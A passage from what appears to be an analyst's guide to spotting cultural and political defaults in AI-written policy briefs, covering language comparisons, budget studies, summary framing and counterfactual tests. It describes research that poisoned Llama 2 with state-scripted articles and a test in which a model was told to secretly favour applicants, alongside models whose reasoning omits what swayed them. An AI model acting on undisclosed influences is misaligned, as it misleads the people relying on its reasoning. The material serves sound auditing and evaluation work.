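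The language of a prompt can change the values in a model's answers as well as the countries it assumes. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compares how GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE respond to the same tasks in English and Chinese. In Chinese, both models' responses put more emphasis on relationships with other people and on the context of events. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that this doesn't hold for every model and language. Compared with English prompts that named the same country, prompts in the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist.

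*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) also compares answers by language, and uses a model to label the culture each answer reflects. The six possible labels include Chinese, Indian and "African". The "African" label doesn't distinguish an answer that suits Ghana from one that suits Ethiopia.

### Writing as an insider or an outsider

A text can have a cultural default even when the prompt names the country, because the writer may describe the place as an insider or an outsider. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people. They used 4,000 prompts, split equally among ten countries, and a language model judged whether the reporter seemed like an insider or an outsider.

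For the US, the reporter seemed to be an insider in more than 88 per cent of scripts on average. Depending on the model, the reporter seemed to be an outsider in 53 to 68 per cent of scripts for Zambia, the only African country in the test, and in 73 to 94 per cent for Papua New Guinea.

The vocabulary also differed by country. Words typical of the American interviews included "inclusion" and "individualism". Those for Pakistan included "sacrifice" and "devotion", and those for Papua New Guinea included "tribes" and "ceremonial". Reporters in the American scripts asked people what they thought, while reporters elsewhere often asked about tradition or how it conflicts with modern life.

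Four of the five models were small, and the fifth was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so newer models may do better. The US was the only rich Western country in the test, so the results don't show whether models would write about Germany as insiders. An English-language interview in Zambia could plausibly be for foreign readers, in which case an outsider's questions would be reasonable.

A reviewer can look for the same signs in a policy brief. A brief on American pensions might discuss what retired people want, while one on Zambian pensions discusses "traditional family structures". The second writer treats American families as normal and Zambian families as something to explain.

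### Where the defaults come from

The obvious explanation is that models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, is in English, and about 0.01 per cent is in Swahili. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models mentioned a wider range of countries in languages with more text in the archive (rank correlation 0.84). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since those languages also differ in other ways.

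Comparing models before and after post-training gives more direct evidence. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight *base models*, which have been through pretraining only, with their post-trained versions. They tested the models in English and measured how evenly the answers were spread across countries, using normalised entropy, which is 1 when every country gets an equal share and 0 when one country gets everything. Average entropy fell from 0.73 to 0.65 after post-training, with a drop in seven of the eight pairs. The post-trained models named more countries in total, but their answers were more concentrated on a few.

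They conclude that post-training increases the focus on both Japan and the US. Their figures support this better for Japan, which gained mentions in all eight pairs, than for the US, which gained in four and lost in four. The base models also left more questions unanswered, and the average American share hardly changed after adjusting for that.

The OLMo models allow a closer look because their developers also release a version from partway through post-training, after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers. The table shows how many times each version mentioned Japan or the US in response to the 1,320 English questions.

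| Model and country | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Japan | 64 | 130 | 163 |
| OLMo-2-7B, US | 97 | 520 | 566 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Japan | 61 | 361 | 221 |
| OLMo-2-32B, US | 216 | 390 | 368 |
| OLMo-3-7B, Japan | 35 | 395 | 478 |
| OLMo-3-7B, US | 186 | 212 | 171 |

Most of the large changes came with supervised fine-tuning, and later training did not undo them. The example answers are therefore a likely source of the concentration, though the researchers did not check how often those answers mention either country.

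Base models cannot follow instructions reliably, so they received a different prompt with worked examples, which could explain part of the change. In a check that gave final versions of OLMo the base-model prompt, the US and Japan still often ranked highest.

Mor-Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving base and post-trained models the same three neutral examples. Post-training increased the excess of American answers in every model family they tested. It also tended to make models treat countries that share a language more equally. Both changes may occur because post-trained models list more possible answers. This gives smaller countries a chance to appear, but the extra answer is often the American one. Across models, the increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in American ones.

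Post-training therefore changes which defaults appear, and in some tasks it makes them more American. It is less clear why the example answers or the people grading them would have this effect. Jeripity Venkata suggests that graders come mostly from individualist societies and that self-help books and relationship forums supply much of the advice in the training text. Both ideas are plausible, but his audit didn't test them.

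Whatever the cause, models from different companies and countries have similar leanings, which is another reason not to rely on a second model to find everything the first one missed.

### The dispute over measurement

Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, questioned tests that make models choose from fixed options. They found that models often answered differently when they could reply freely, and that rewording a question could also change the answer. So a forced choice may reveal little about what a model would write in a brief.

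Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 cultural survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format. Some versions listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important", and others reversed the order. Some asked for a number, and others for the full wording of the option.

Countries typically differed by 0.114 (the standard deviation) on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A model's answers could therefore appear to shift from one country's to another's because someone reversed the order of the options.

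In the next test, the models compared job application cover letters written in different cultural styles, such as individualist or collectivist. For some styles, the models' preferences changed substantially when they were asked to give reasons before the rating, or to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

They also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The model produced a ranking when it had to prefer one country's people, but chose the neutral option every time one was available. This is good evidence that the forced format created the ranking. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o has no leaning, because Bai and colleagues found that models that show little bias when asked directly can still produce stereotyped associations.

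Khan and colleagues also grouped countries by one or two cultural dimensions and compared the groups with those based on all six. The match was little better than chance, both for survey data and for models' answers. Individualism in a model's answers about marriage is therefore a poor guide to the assumptions about saving or authority in a policy brief it writes.

Forced-choice questions can also overstate how well a model follows local norms when it writes freely. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares models' multiple-choice and free answers about the norms of 75 countries. When a model had picked the right behaviour from a list, its free answer matched that behaviour only 65 per cent of the time for Llama, 69 per cent for Gemma and 81 per cent for Qwen.

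Several other results show less Western bias than one might expect. When models can choose any country, they usually choose one where people speak the user's language. On questions about culture and leisure, American answers are not much more common than they would be by chance, and one model, Falcon 3, showed almost no excess of American answers overall. The models' advice about challenging a manager was more deferential than the survey scores predicted.

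These objections most weaken claims about exact distances and rankings. A reviewer shouldn't rely on a statement such as "this model has American values" or on the +1.85 for Nigeria. The objections do less to weaken the finding that models overuse a few prominent countries, because that pattern appears in both free and multiple-choice answers, across dozens of models and under several scoring methods. The overused countries vary with the task and the language.

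The finding that models' advice in English leans towards personal autonomy also holds up fairly well, because it appeared in free text from all three models in the audit and doesn't depend on the survey comparison. But researchers still need to confirm it with more than ten dilemmas and with human judges in the countries concerned. The evidence on insiders and outsiders also comes from free text. It showed a large contrast between the US and everywhere else, but the contrast may not be as large in current models.

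### What to expect in the Ghana brief

The table applies this evidence to the five implicit assumptions first identified in the Ghana brief and to the brief's remark about parents becoming a burden.

| Assumption | Relevant evidence | How far to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Older people want to live independently | English advice strongly favoured autonomy, and one dilemma concerned ageing parents | Quite likely |
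| Support from children is a burden | The same advice gave family a low weight | Quite likely |
| The household is a couple and their children | Models favoured British and American answers about food, family and leisure, but nobody asked who lives together | Possible |
| The state is the provider | The dilemmas set individuals against families, not families against the state | No clear prediction |
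| The instrument is contributory insurance | Models often add American institutions, but many countries have contributory pensions, including Ghana | No clear prediction |
| Most workers are on a payroll | None of the tests measured this | No clear prediction |

The Ghana prompt names a country, which should weaken some of these defaults without removing them. When prompts in *The Culture Within* described a local value but didn't name the country, models' answers fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries about 20 percentage points better than those of the other 70 countries. Naming the country as well reduced the gap to 6–7 points. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, English-language advice to Nigerian users scored 4.17 when they didn't mention their country and 3.78 when they did, and even the lower score was on the individualist side.

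"Quite likely" describes what a model tends to write, which may be right for some readers. Many older people in Accra, for example, may want a home of their own. The evidence gives a reviewer a reason to check that line early, preferably by asking older people there.

These studies concentrate on values and customs because surveys provide a basis for comparison, so it would be a mistake to check only the lines they point to. The most damaging assumption in the Ghana brief is that workers have employers, and a reviewer who looked only for Western values could miss it.

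## Comparing the analysis across languages, models and real policies

A reviewer can look for what a brief takes for granted by repeating the task in another language, giving it to another model, or comparing the brief with what the country already does. Any difference between the versions points to a choice in the brief that could have gone another way. This method can miss some choices, because all the versions may share the same assumption.

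### Repeating the task in another language

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Ask someone fluent in both languages to translate the prompt, and a second person to translate it back, to check that "support" hasn't turned into "money".
2. Keep the facts the same. If the original names a country, the translation must name it too.
3. Run each version at least five times with the same model, starting a new conversation each time.
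4. Before reading the answers, decide which features to compare, such as whose laws and agencies appear, who pays, who provides care and what counts as success.
5. Translate all the answers into one language and shuffle them, so that the person marking the features can't tell which prompt produced which answer.
6. Count how often each feature appears for each language.

Suppose a reviewer does this with the Ghana prompt in English and in Twi, which many Ghanaians speak at home, and gets these invented counts:

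| Feature of the brief | English (5 briefs) | Twi (5 briefs) |
|---|---|---|
| Employers deduct contributions from pay | 5 | 5 |
| The goal is a separate home | 4 | 1 |
| Relatives who provide care receive help | 1 | 4 |

The second row suggests that independent living is a default that came with the English prompt, but five briefs per language is a very small sample. If language made no difference and five of the ten briefs had the feature, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. With ten briefs in each language and the same proportions, the chance would be about one in forty. The method can also miss assumptions that appear in every brief, such as the payroll assumption in the first row.

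The clearest evidence for comparing languages concerns which country's institutions a model assumes when the prompt names no country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh tested four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones. They used 60 such prompts, all short, such as "The public pension system for retirees", each in English and Chinese. They ran each prompt under three conditions: no added instruction, an instruction to be helpful and concise, and an instruction to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 responses (60 prompts × 7 models × 2 languages × 3 conditions) and recorded which country's laws or agencies each one relied on.

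The table gives the results with no added instruction, as percentages of responses.

| Developers | Prompt | US framework | Chinese framework | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
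| Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |

Wang and Suresh summarise the effect as a language gap:

gap = share of Chinese-language prompts that get a Chinese framework − share of English-language prompts that get one

For the American models, the gap is 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 17.1 to 65.0, partly because only four models were American. But the gap was positive for each of the seven models under all three conditions, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

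Without an added instruction, most answers to English prompts compared several countries or stayed general, which is reasonable when the question names no country. Instructing the models to give one answer largely stopped this, and 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts then used a US framework, as mentioned earlier. With Chinese prompts, 53.3 per cent of responses used a Chinese framework, and most of the others remained general. In English, the Chinese developers' models used a US framework more often than the American developers' models did (81.1 per cent against 69.6). A reviewer therefore can't avoid an American default just by switching to a Chinese model and keeping the prompt in English.

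Policy briefs usually have to end with one recommendation, which may similarly lead a model to settle on one country's institutions. Nobody has tested this on briefs, and this study's prompts were phrases of a few words rather than realistic requests.

Wang and Suresh also caution that the Chinese prompts differ from the English ones in wording as well as language, and that companies may add hidden instructions to their models. The gap is therefore the difference a user would see, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language. They add that the study covers only two languages and did not measure whether users notice or act on the wrong country's rules. One person labelled all the responses, although a second person who labelled 150 of them agreed fairly well (kappa 0.78).

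They recommend that a model ask which country the user means, or say at the start of its answer which country's rules it is describing. A user can get the same result by naming the country in the prompt and asking the model to say where each institution in the brief comes from. In the Ghana brief, the model would have to say whether Ghana's labour inspectors have the power to check pension contributions.

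#### Changes in attitude

The language of a prompt can also change how favourably a model writes about a policy. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) took 30 issues concerning the United States and 30 concerning China from news reports. They put each issue into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as one for a report outline, in three framings and two languages. This gave 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Another model then graded the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con".

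On the Chinese issues, DeepSeek-V3 wrote entirely favourable texts for 10.9 per cent of prompts in English and 30.2 per cent of prompts in Chinese. The share also rose for the American models, from 6.0 to 22.1 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.0 to 16.7 per cent for Llama 3.3.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and developer using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Changing the language produced an average divergence of 0.0663, and changing between American and Chinese models produced 0.0559. The two effects are close, so a reviewer with time for only one comparison has no general reason to prefer either, although the developer mattered more on most of the American issues.

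Some of the shift may be a change in tone that has little to do with China. GPT-4o-mini's texts on the American issues were also entirely favourable more often in Chinese (18.5 per cent against 10.2). These results are hard to interpret because the American issues included closer ties between China and Russia, and praise for those ties is not praise for the United States. Testing an unrelated topic in both languages helps to separate a general change in tone from a change of view.

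The version in the local language is not necessarily the more authentic one, because the text that models learn from can include state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with such articles. The share was between 3 and 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

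They then gave Llama 2 additional training to test whether such text could change a model. After it was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese news from the same period had a weaker effect, and general Chinese web text had the weakest.

Companies don't publish their training data, so for commercial models the researchers could only compare answers. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompt, one given in Chinese and one in English, with both answers presented in the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt to be more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

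The pattern extends beyond China. In 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and countries with a free press differ from the others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their additional training may not resemble what companies do. According to Messing, one of the researchers, the original tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the team has since replicated the language comparison with newer models. Newer models also complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

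A brief in the local language may therefore use more local institutions and also be less critical of the ministry that runs them. Models also have far less text to learn from in a language such as Twi than in English, so a Twi brief may be vague only because the model writes Twi badly.

### Giving the task to another model

A second model is easier to find than a translator. The reviewer gives that model the original prompt word for word, several times, and records the model, version, date and settings, because an update can change the results.

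Two briefs written from scratch differ in so many ways that the important differences can be hard to see. It therefore helps to give both models the same finished document as well:

1. Ask each model what the document is for.
2. Give each model the same checklist of possible aims, and ask how much weight the document gives each one, with quotations.
3. Where one model reports an aim that the other missed, look up the quotation and decide whether it supports the claim.

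*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a detailed checklist can change what models find in a policy. The researchers gave models the Biden administration's rule on which countries could obtain the most powerful American AI systems. When asked only what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok agreed that it was about national security. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also found cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still treated the rule mainly as an export control. An analyst who relied on Grok might have advised on trade and left out the duties the rule would impose on companies.

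Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind this comparison in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*. They interviewed 24 specialists and drew up scoring guides for five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed their own scoring model using 91 policies, mostly American, and tested it on 883 more documents from a Georgetown University database. They gave the commercial models the same scoring guides.

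Grok reduced a bill to one dominant aim in nearly two-thirds of cases, and in over a third it gave a single aim more than 80 per cent of the total weight. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several aims. Like Grok, two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, often gave an aim a score of zero. The pattern was similar in both sets of documents, so it probably isn't specific to the first 91.

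These results show that the choice of model can change what a policy seems to be about, but they don't show which model is right. Some bills have one main aim, so a model that finds more aims isn't necessarily more accurate. Carvão and colleagues say that treating overlap between aims as informative is itself a choice that affects the results.

They also disclose the other choices in their method. They left out labour, copyright and several other subjects to keep the project manageable. Within safety and security, testing counts for 25 per cent of the score and whistleblower protection for 10 per cent, and different weights would give different scores. The specialists they interviewed found the weights too abstract to criticise. One also objected that industrial policy is a means rather than an aim. The scores measure what a document emphasises, not whether the policy would work, and they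 reflect American data and expertise.

Carvão and colleagues also can't tell whether the differences between models come from training, product design, hidden instructions or ordinary variation between runs. They suspect all four contribute.

Like the fixed fields described earlier, a checklist misses whatever its author didn't think of. The reviewer should add "other aims" and "needs that the document does not address" to the list, and ask someone outside the project to suggest more.

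### Setting the analysis beside real policy

Existing laws and budgets give the reviewer something to compare with a brief that didn't come from a language model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the current law, the latest budget, the government's stated reasons for its policy and figures on whom it reaches.
2. Check that the brief and the official documents use the same categories.
3. Mark each recommendation as continuing the present policy, changing it openly, or changing it without saying so.
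4. For each unstated change, look for the reason. The model may not have known the policy, the prompt may have pushed it in another direction, or the brief may rest on a different view of what matters.
5. Correct the mistakes, and state any remaining change along with who would gain and who would lose.

The first step in the Ghana brief includes finding out how the existing pension scheme collects money from people without an employer. That question leads directly to the payroll assumption, which every brief in the invented language test shared.

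#### Official reasons for laws

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026), a study of Romanian legislation, suggests where models are most likely to fill gaps badly. Lucau and Voicu gave six models descriptions of 15 legislative changes. Each model wrote the likely official justification for each change five times, making 450 texts. Another model then scored how closely each text matched the real explanatory memorandum, from 1 to 5.

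The three stronger models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged more than 4.6, and three versions of Llama averaged between 3.75 and 4.00. All six did best on laws that put European Union directives into effect or changed procedures, which averaged 4.53. They did worse on proposals that came from particular domestic circumstances. A proposal to reserve money for a specific religious institution averaged 3.93. In such cases, the models wrote plausible general reasons that had no basis in the proposal.

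The differences are probably larger than they look, because the grading model never gave a score below 3. It also tended to give longer texts higher scores (correlation 0.56), and the stronger models wrote more, so length may explain part of their lead. With only 15 proposals, the contrast between types of law is tentative.

Good coverage of the arguments could also make readers less likely to check the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for including the right arguments but 4.09 for factual accuracy, and it sometimes invented article numbers or gave wrong dates.

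For a policy analyst, this means checking most carefully whatever is specific to the country. Ghana's pension law may resemble laws elsewhere, so a model may describe it well. If a district assembly arranges with local churches to feed older people, the model is more likely to describe this in generic terms, as "community engagement".

#### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

Budgets allow a more exact comparison. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among 12 areas. The prompt gave the budget's size and described the country's main problems. Each model produced six budgets for Spain and six for Germany, 48 in total.

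The researchers compared the results with approximate spending shares based on figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Pensions and services for older people make up 40 to 45 per cent of European social spending. The models allocated these an average of 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany. Claude came closest, with 25.6 per cent in Spain, and GPT-4o was furthest away, with 7.9 per cent. The models allocated far more than the actual share to housing and about twice the actual share to employment.

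The categories in this comparison don't match, which is a serious problem. The models had to divide one budget among all areas, including education, justice and the environment, but the reference shares already add up to roughly 100 per cent without those areas. A model that allocated anything to schools therefore had to fall below the reference share in another area. One way to adjust for this is to compare only the five areas with figures on both sides and scale each column to add up to 100. The last two columns do this, using the midpoints of the reference ranges.

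| Area | Models' average (%) | Reference (%) | Models, five areas only (%) | Reference, five areas only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3 | 42.5 | 26 | 49 |
| Health | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31 | 32 |
| Employment | 11.2 | 5.5 | 19 | 6 |
| Housing | 8.7 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Family | 5.9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

After this rough adjustment, the shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear. Pensions still get only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment grows. The main finding still holds, but a reviewer who skipped the second step of the procedure would have reported the health and family shortfalls as biases, when they may come from the categories.

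Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models' output reflects public debate, which focuses more on housing and youth unemployment than on pension commitments. This is plausible, but their prompt is another possible cause. It mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28 per cent for Spain, and housing shortages for Germany. It also mentioned ageing in both countries, so the prompt can't easily explain the whole pattern. Rerunning the task without the list of problems would help separate the two explanations.

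The models' budgets differed little between Spain and Germany. GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9 per cent in Spain and 8.0 per cent in Germany, and its other shares barely changed. DeepSeek's two budgets were also nearly the same. Claude adapted most, putting pensions first in Spain, where the prompt stressed ageing and underfunded long-term care, and health first in Germany. Grok gave migration 3.4 per cent in Spain and 4.8 per cent in Germany, where the prompt mentioned more than two million refugees.

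Spain and Germany divide their actual social spending in broadly similar ways, so similar budgets are not necessarily a mistake here. Comparing Germany with Ghana would be a harder test. If a model gave both countries almost the same budget, that would be much clearer evidence that it was applying one idea of a welfare state to every country.

Repeated runs were important in this study too. For Spain, Claude's pension share stayed between about 24 and 26 per cent, but DeepSeek's health share ranged from 7 to 24 per cent. A single DeepSeek run could have given either figure.

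#### Real policy as a comparison

A difference from real policy doesn't show that a model is wrong. Pension spending reflects promises governments made decades ago, the voting power of older people and the difficulty of changing policy. Spain's actual budget doesn't prove that the country spends the right amount on housing, and a critic of Spanish policy might welcome the models' budgets. Likewise, the Romanian memoranda give the reasons a bill's sponsors chose to publish, which may not include the ones that mattered most to them.

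A good brief can recommend changing current policy, but readers need to know how large the proposed change is. Spain spends about 12.6 per cent of GDP on pensions. Using the figures in the prompt, that is roughly $190 billion a year, while the models' average share would provide about $60 billion. A writer could deliberately recommend cutting pensions by two-thirds, but should not do so by accident.

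Such accidents could influence real decisions. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán describe an experiment by Fisher and colleagues (2024) in which people divided a budget among four areas of government before and after talking to a model. Their budgets moved towards the model's political leaning, even when that leaning conflicted with their own. Knowing more about AI reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

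### What agreement between models is worth

The two models with the most similar budgets were Claude, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one. The correlation between their average budgets was 0.99 for Spain and 0.97 for Germany. This similarity does not show that the budgets are free of national bias, let alone close to objective.

To begin with, a correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and they can do this while being far apart. Suppose two models divide a budget among pensions, health, schools and housing:

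- Model A: 45, 25, 20 and 10 per cent
- Model B: 35, 25, 22.5 and 17.5 per cent

The correlation is exactly 1 because each of B's shares is half as far from 25 per cent as A's, yet B gives pensions 10 percentage points less. Among the real models, Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 per cent and DeepSeek gave them 16.4, despite the correlation of 0.99.

Even if the two budgets had been identical, the models could have made the same mistake, just as two models can miss the same assumptions. All four models in the study gave pensions far less than their actual share.

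The value of agreement depends on how likely it would be if the assumption were wrong:

strength of evidence = chance of agreement if the assumption is right ÷ chance of agreement if it is wrong

Suppose two models both assume payroll employment 90 per cent of the time when writing about a country where most workers have employers. If they also do so 90 per cent of the time for a country where most workers don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and their agreement is no evidence that most workers in a given country have employers. If they both do so only 30 per cent of the time for the second country, the ratio is 3, which is modest support. A reviewer rarely knows these probabilities, but GPT-4o's nearly identical budgets for Spain and Germany suggest that some models don't adapt much to the country.

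*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The models' answers varied less than those of politicians within most of the parties. They agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and were significantly left of centre in 9 of 13 policy areas. When asked about real Swiss referendums, with concrete trade-offs and arguments on both sides, the models moved towards two parties of the centre and centre-right. Two models voted No regardless of a proposal's political direction.

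*Left Leaning Models* (2025) also found a left-wing leaning in models' ratings of economic policies. It used a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher varies several features of invented policies together and calculates how much each feature affects the ratings. For pensions, the features might be the effects on poverty, public debt and growth. This can reveal priorities that wouldn't appear in a model's answers to direct questions. But ratings of invented policies may not predict what a model will recommend for a real one, as the Swiss results show. The social budgets don't fit a simple left-wing leaning either, since one might expect a left-leaning model to spend generously on pensions.

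Models can therefore agree closely and share a political leaning on one task, then lean differently on the next. A disagreement between two models gives the reviewer a choice to examine. If they agree, checking official figures or consulting someone the policy would affect is a better use of the remaining time than trying a third model.

### Checking a summary against its source

Policy analysts also use models to summarise laws, consultations and reports. A summary should not change the meaning of the original document, so here the original does serve as a standard.

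Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured one kind of change. They labelled each source text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and calculated how often the two labels differed:

framing change = number of summaries with a different label ÷ total number of summaries

Across the models tested, the label changed in 26.42 per cent of cases. In 10.12 per cent, the summary was noticeably closer to the beginning of the text than to the middle. This could matter in policy work because exceptions and costs often appear late in official documents.

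An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail for four of the models. In summaries of news interviews, the material closest to policy, labels changed in 22 to 26 per cent of cases. Most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1 per cent. A model assigned the labels, so some apparent changes may be labelling mistakes. All four models are small or old by current standards.

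The researchers then had 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries of them, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Of those who read summaries, 84 per cent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the originals. But the researchers had deliberately picked summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the result is weak evidence of how much an average summary affects readers.

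Historical summaries are somewhat closer to policy than headset reviews are. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which short AI-written summaries of historical events shifted readers' political opinions compared with Wikipedia summaries. Karell, one of the researchers, thinks this happened because the events were unfamiliar, and wouldn't expect it for well-known ones. If that is right, an official is more likely to be swayed by an AI-written summary of pensions in a country they have never visited than by one of pensions in their own country.

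Instructing a model to be unbiased does not reliably prevent framing changes. Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the sentiment of the text. With this prompt, framing changes fell from 21.9 to 21.0 per cent for interviews but rose from 14.5 to 15.2 per cent for product reviews. None of the 18 remedies they tested worked for every problem, and several reduced one kind of change while increasing another.

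Positive and negative labels also miss many changes that matter in policy. Suppose a law reads "children and the state share responsibility for the care of older people", and its summary reads "the state will support older people". Both are mildly positive, so they get the same label, even though the summary omits the children's duty.

A reviewer can find such changes by briefly listing who must do what, for whom, under which conditions and why, once for the source and once for the summary. It is best to start with the source, because someone who has already read the summary may look only for the things it mentions. Entman's four functions of a frame also help, since the source and the summary should define the same problem and propose the same remedy.

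## Changing one detail at a time to find unstated influences

Translating a prompt or switching to another model changes many things at once, so a reviewer who finds a difference between two briefs can't tell what caused it. A *counterfactual pair*, two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which minister will read the brief, helps narrow down the cause. If the recommendation shifts the same way across many such pairs, the detail influenced the recommendation, even if neither the brief nor its assumptions list mentions that detail.

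### The method step by step

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unverbalised influences on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Their method has six steps:

1. A language model reads 30 of the inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes details that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the decisions themselves.
2. A second model edits each application into two versions that differ in one proposed detail. A third model checks the pairs, and the researchers drop any detail whose pairs often differ in other important ways.
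3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. A statistical test compares the number of decisions that flipped in each direction.
5. The researchers make the test stricter to allow for the number of details they are testing.
6. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. The detail counts as unverbalised if the reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of them.

The fourth step uses McNemar's test. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the first version gets a yes, and c the number in which only the second does:

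statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test ignores pairs with the same decision in both versions. If the detail has no effect, chance flips should go each way about equally often, so b and c will be close and the statistic will be small. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the detail has no effect.

The fifth step is necessary because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. Someone who tests 20 unrelated details at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if none of the details matters. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Arcuschin and colleagues also added pairs in stages and set much stricter thresholds for the early stages, because repeated checking also produces false alarms.

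### Results on hiring, loans and admissions

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three tasks: choosing job candidates to interview, approving loans and admitting students. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions, across 2,500 inputs. Its reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that flipped when the applicant's religion was changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other.

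The unverbalised effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave it to the user to judge whether a shift is unfair.

Earlier researchers had not looked for some of these influences. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when the application was in formal English, but its reasoning cited the tone in only 2.4 per cent of the cases where changing the tone changed the decision. A village association that uses casual English to request a brief might likewise get different advice than a ministry that writes formally, although the study didn't test this.

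Whether a model mentions an influence depends on the task. In hiring, good English raised one model's approval rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in its reasoning in 79 per cent of cases, so it didn't count as unverbalised. In loan decisions, the effect was below 5 points and the model rarely cited it. A list of hidden influences from one task is therefore a poor guide to other tasks.

A model can also have few unverbalised influences because it comments on everything. In the admissions task, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary answers, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. The method counts any mention of a detail, even one that calls it irrelevant. Grok had no unverbalised influences in that task, but this doesn't mean its decisions were even-handed.

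Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built on the same base, and found three unstated influences on loan decisions in each. Reasoning models had been better at disclosing planted hints, but QwQ-32B showed no such advantage here. Although this was one comparison on one task, it suggests that disclosing a planted hint may be easier than disclosing a habit learned in training.

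To test the method, researchers instructed a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that the model was told to state openly. Subtler influences are probably harder to find.

### Coding a policy brief

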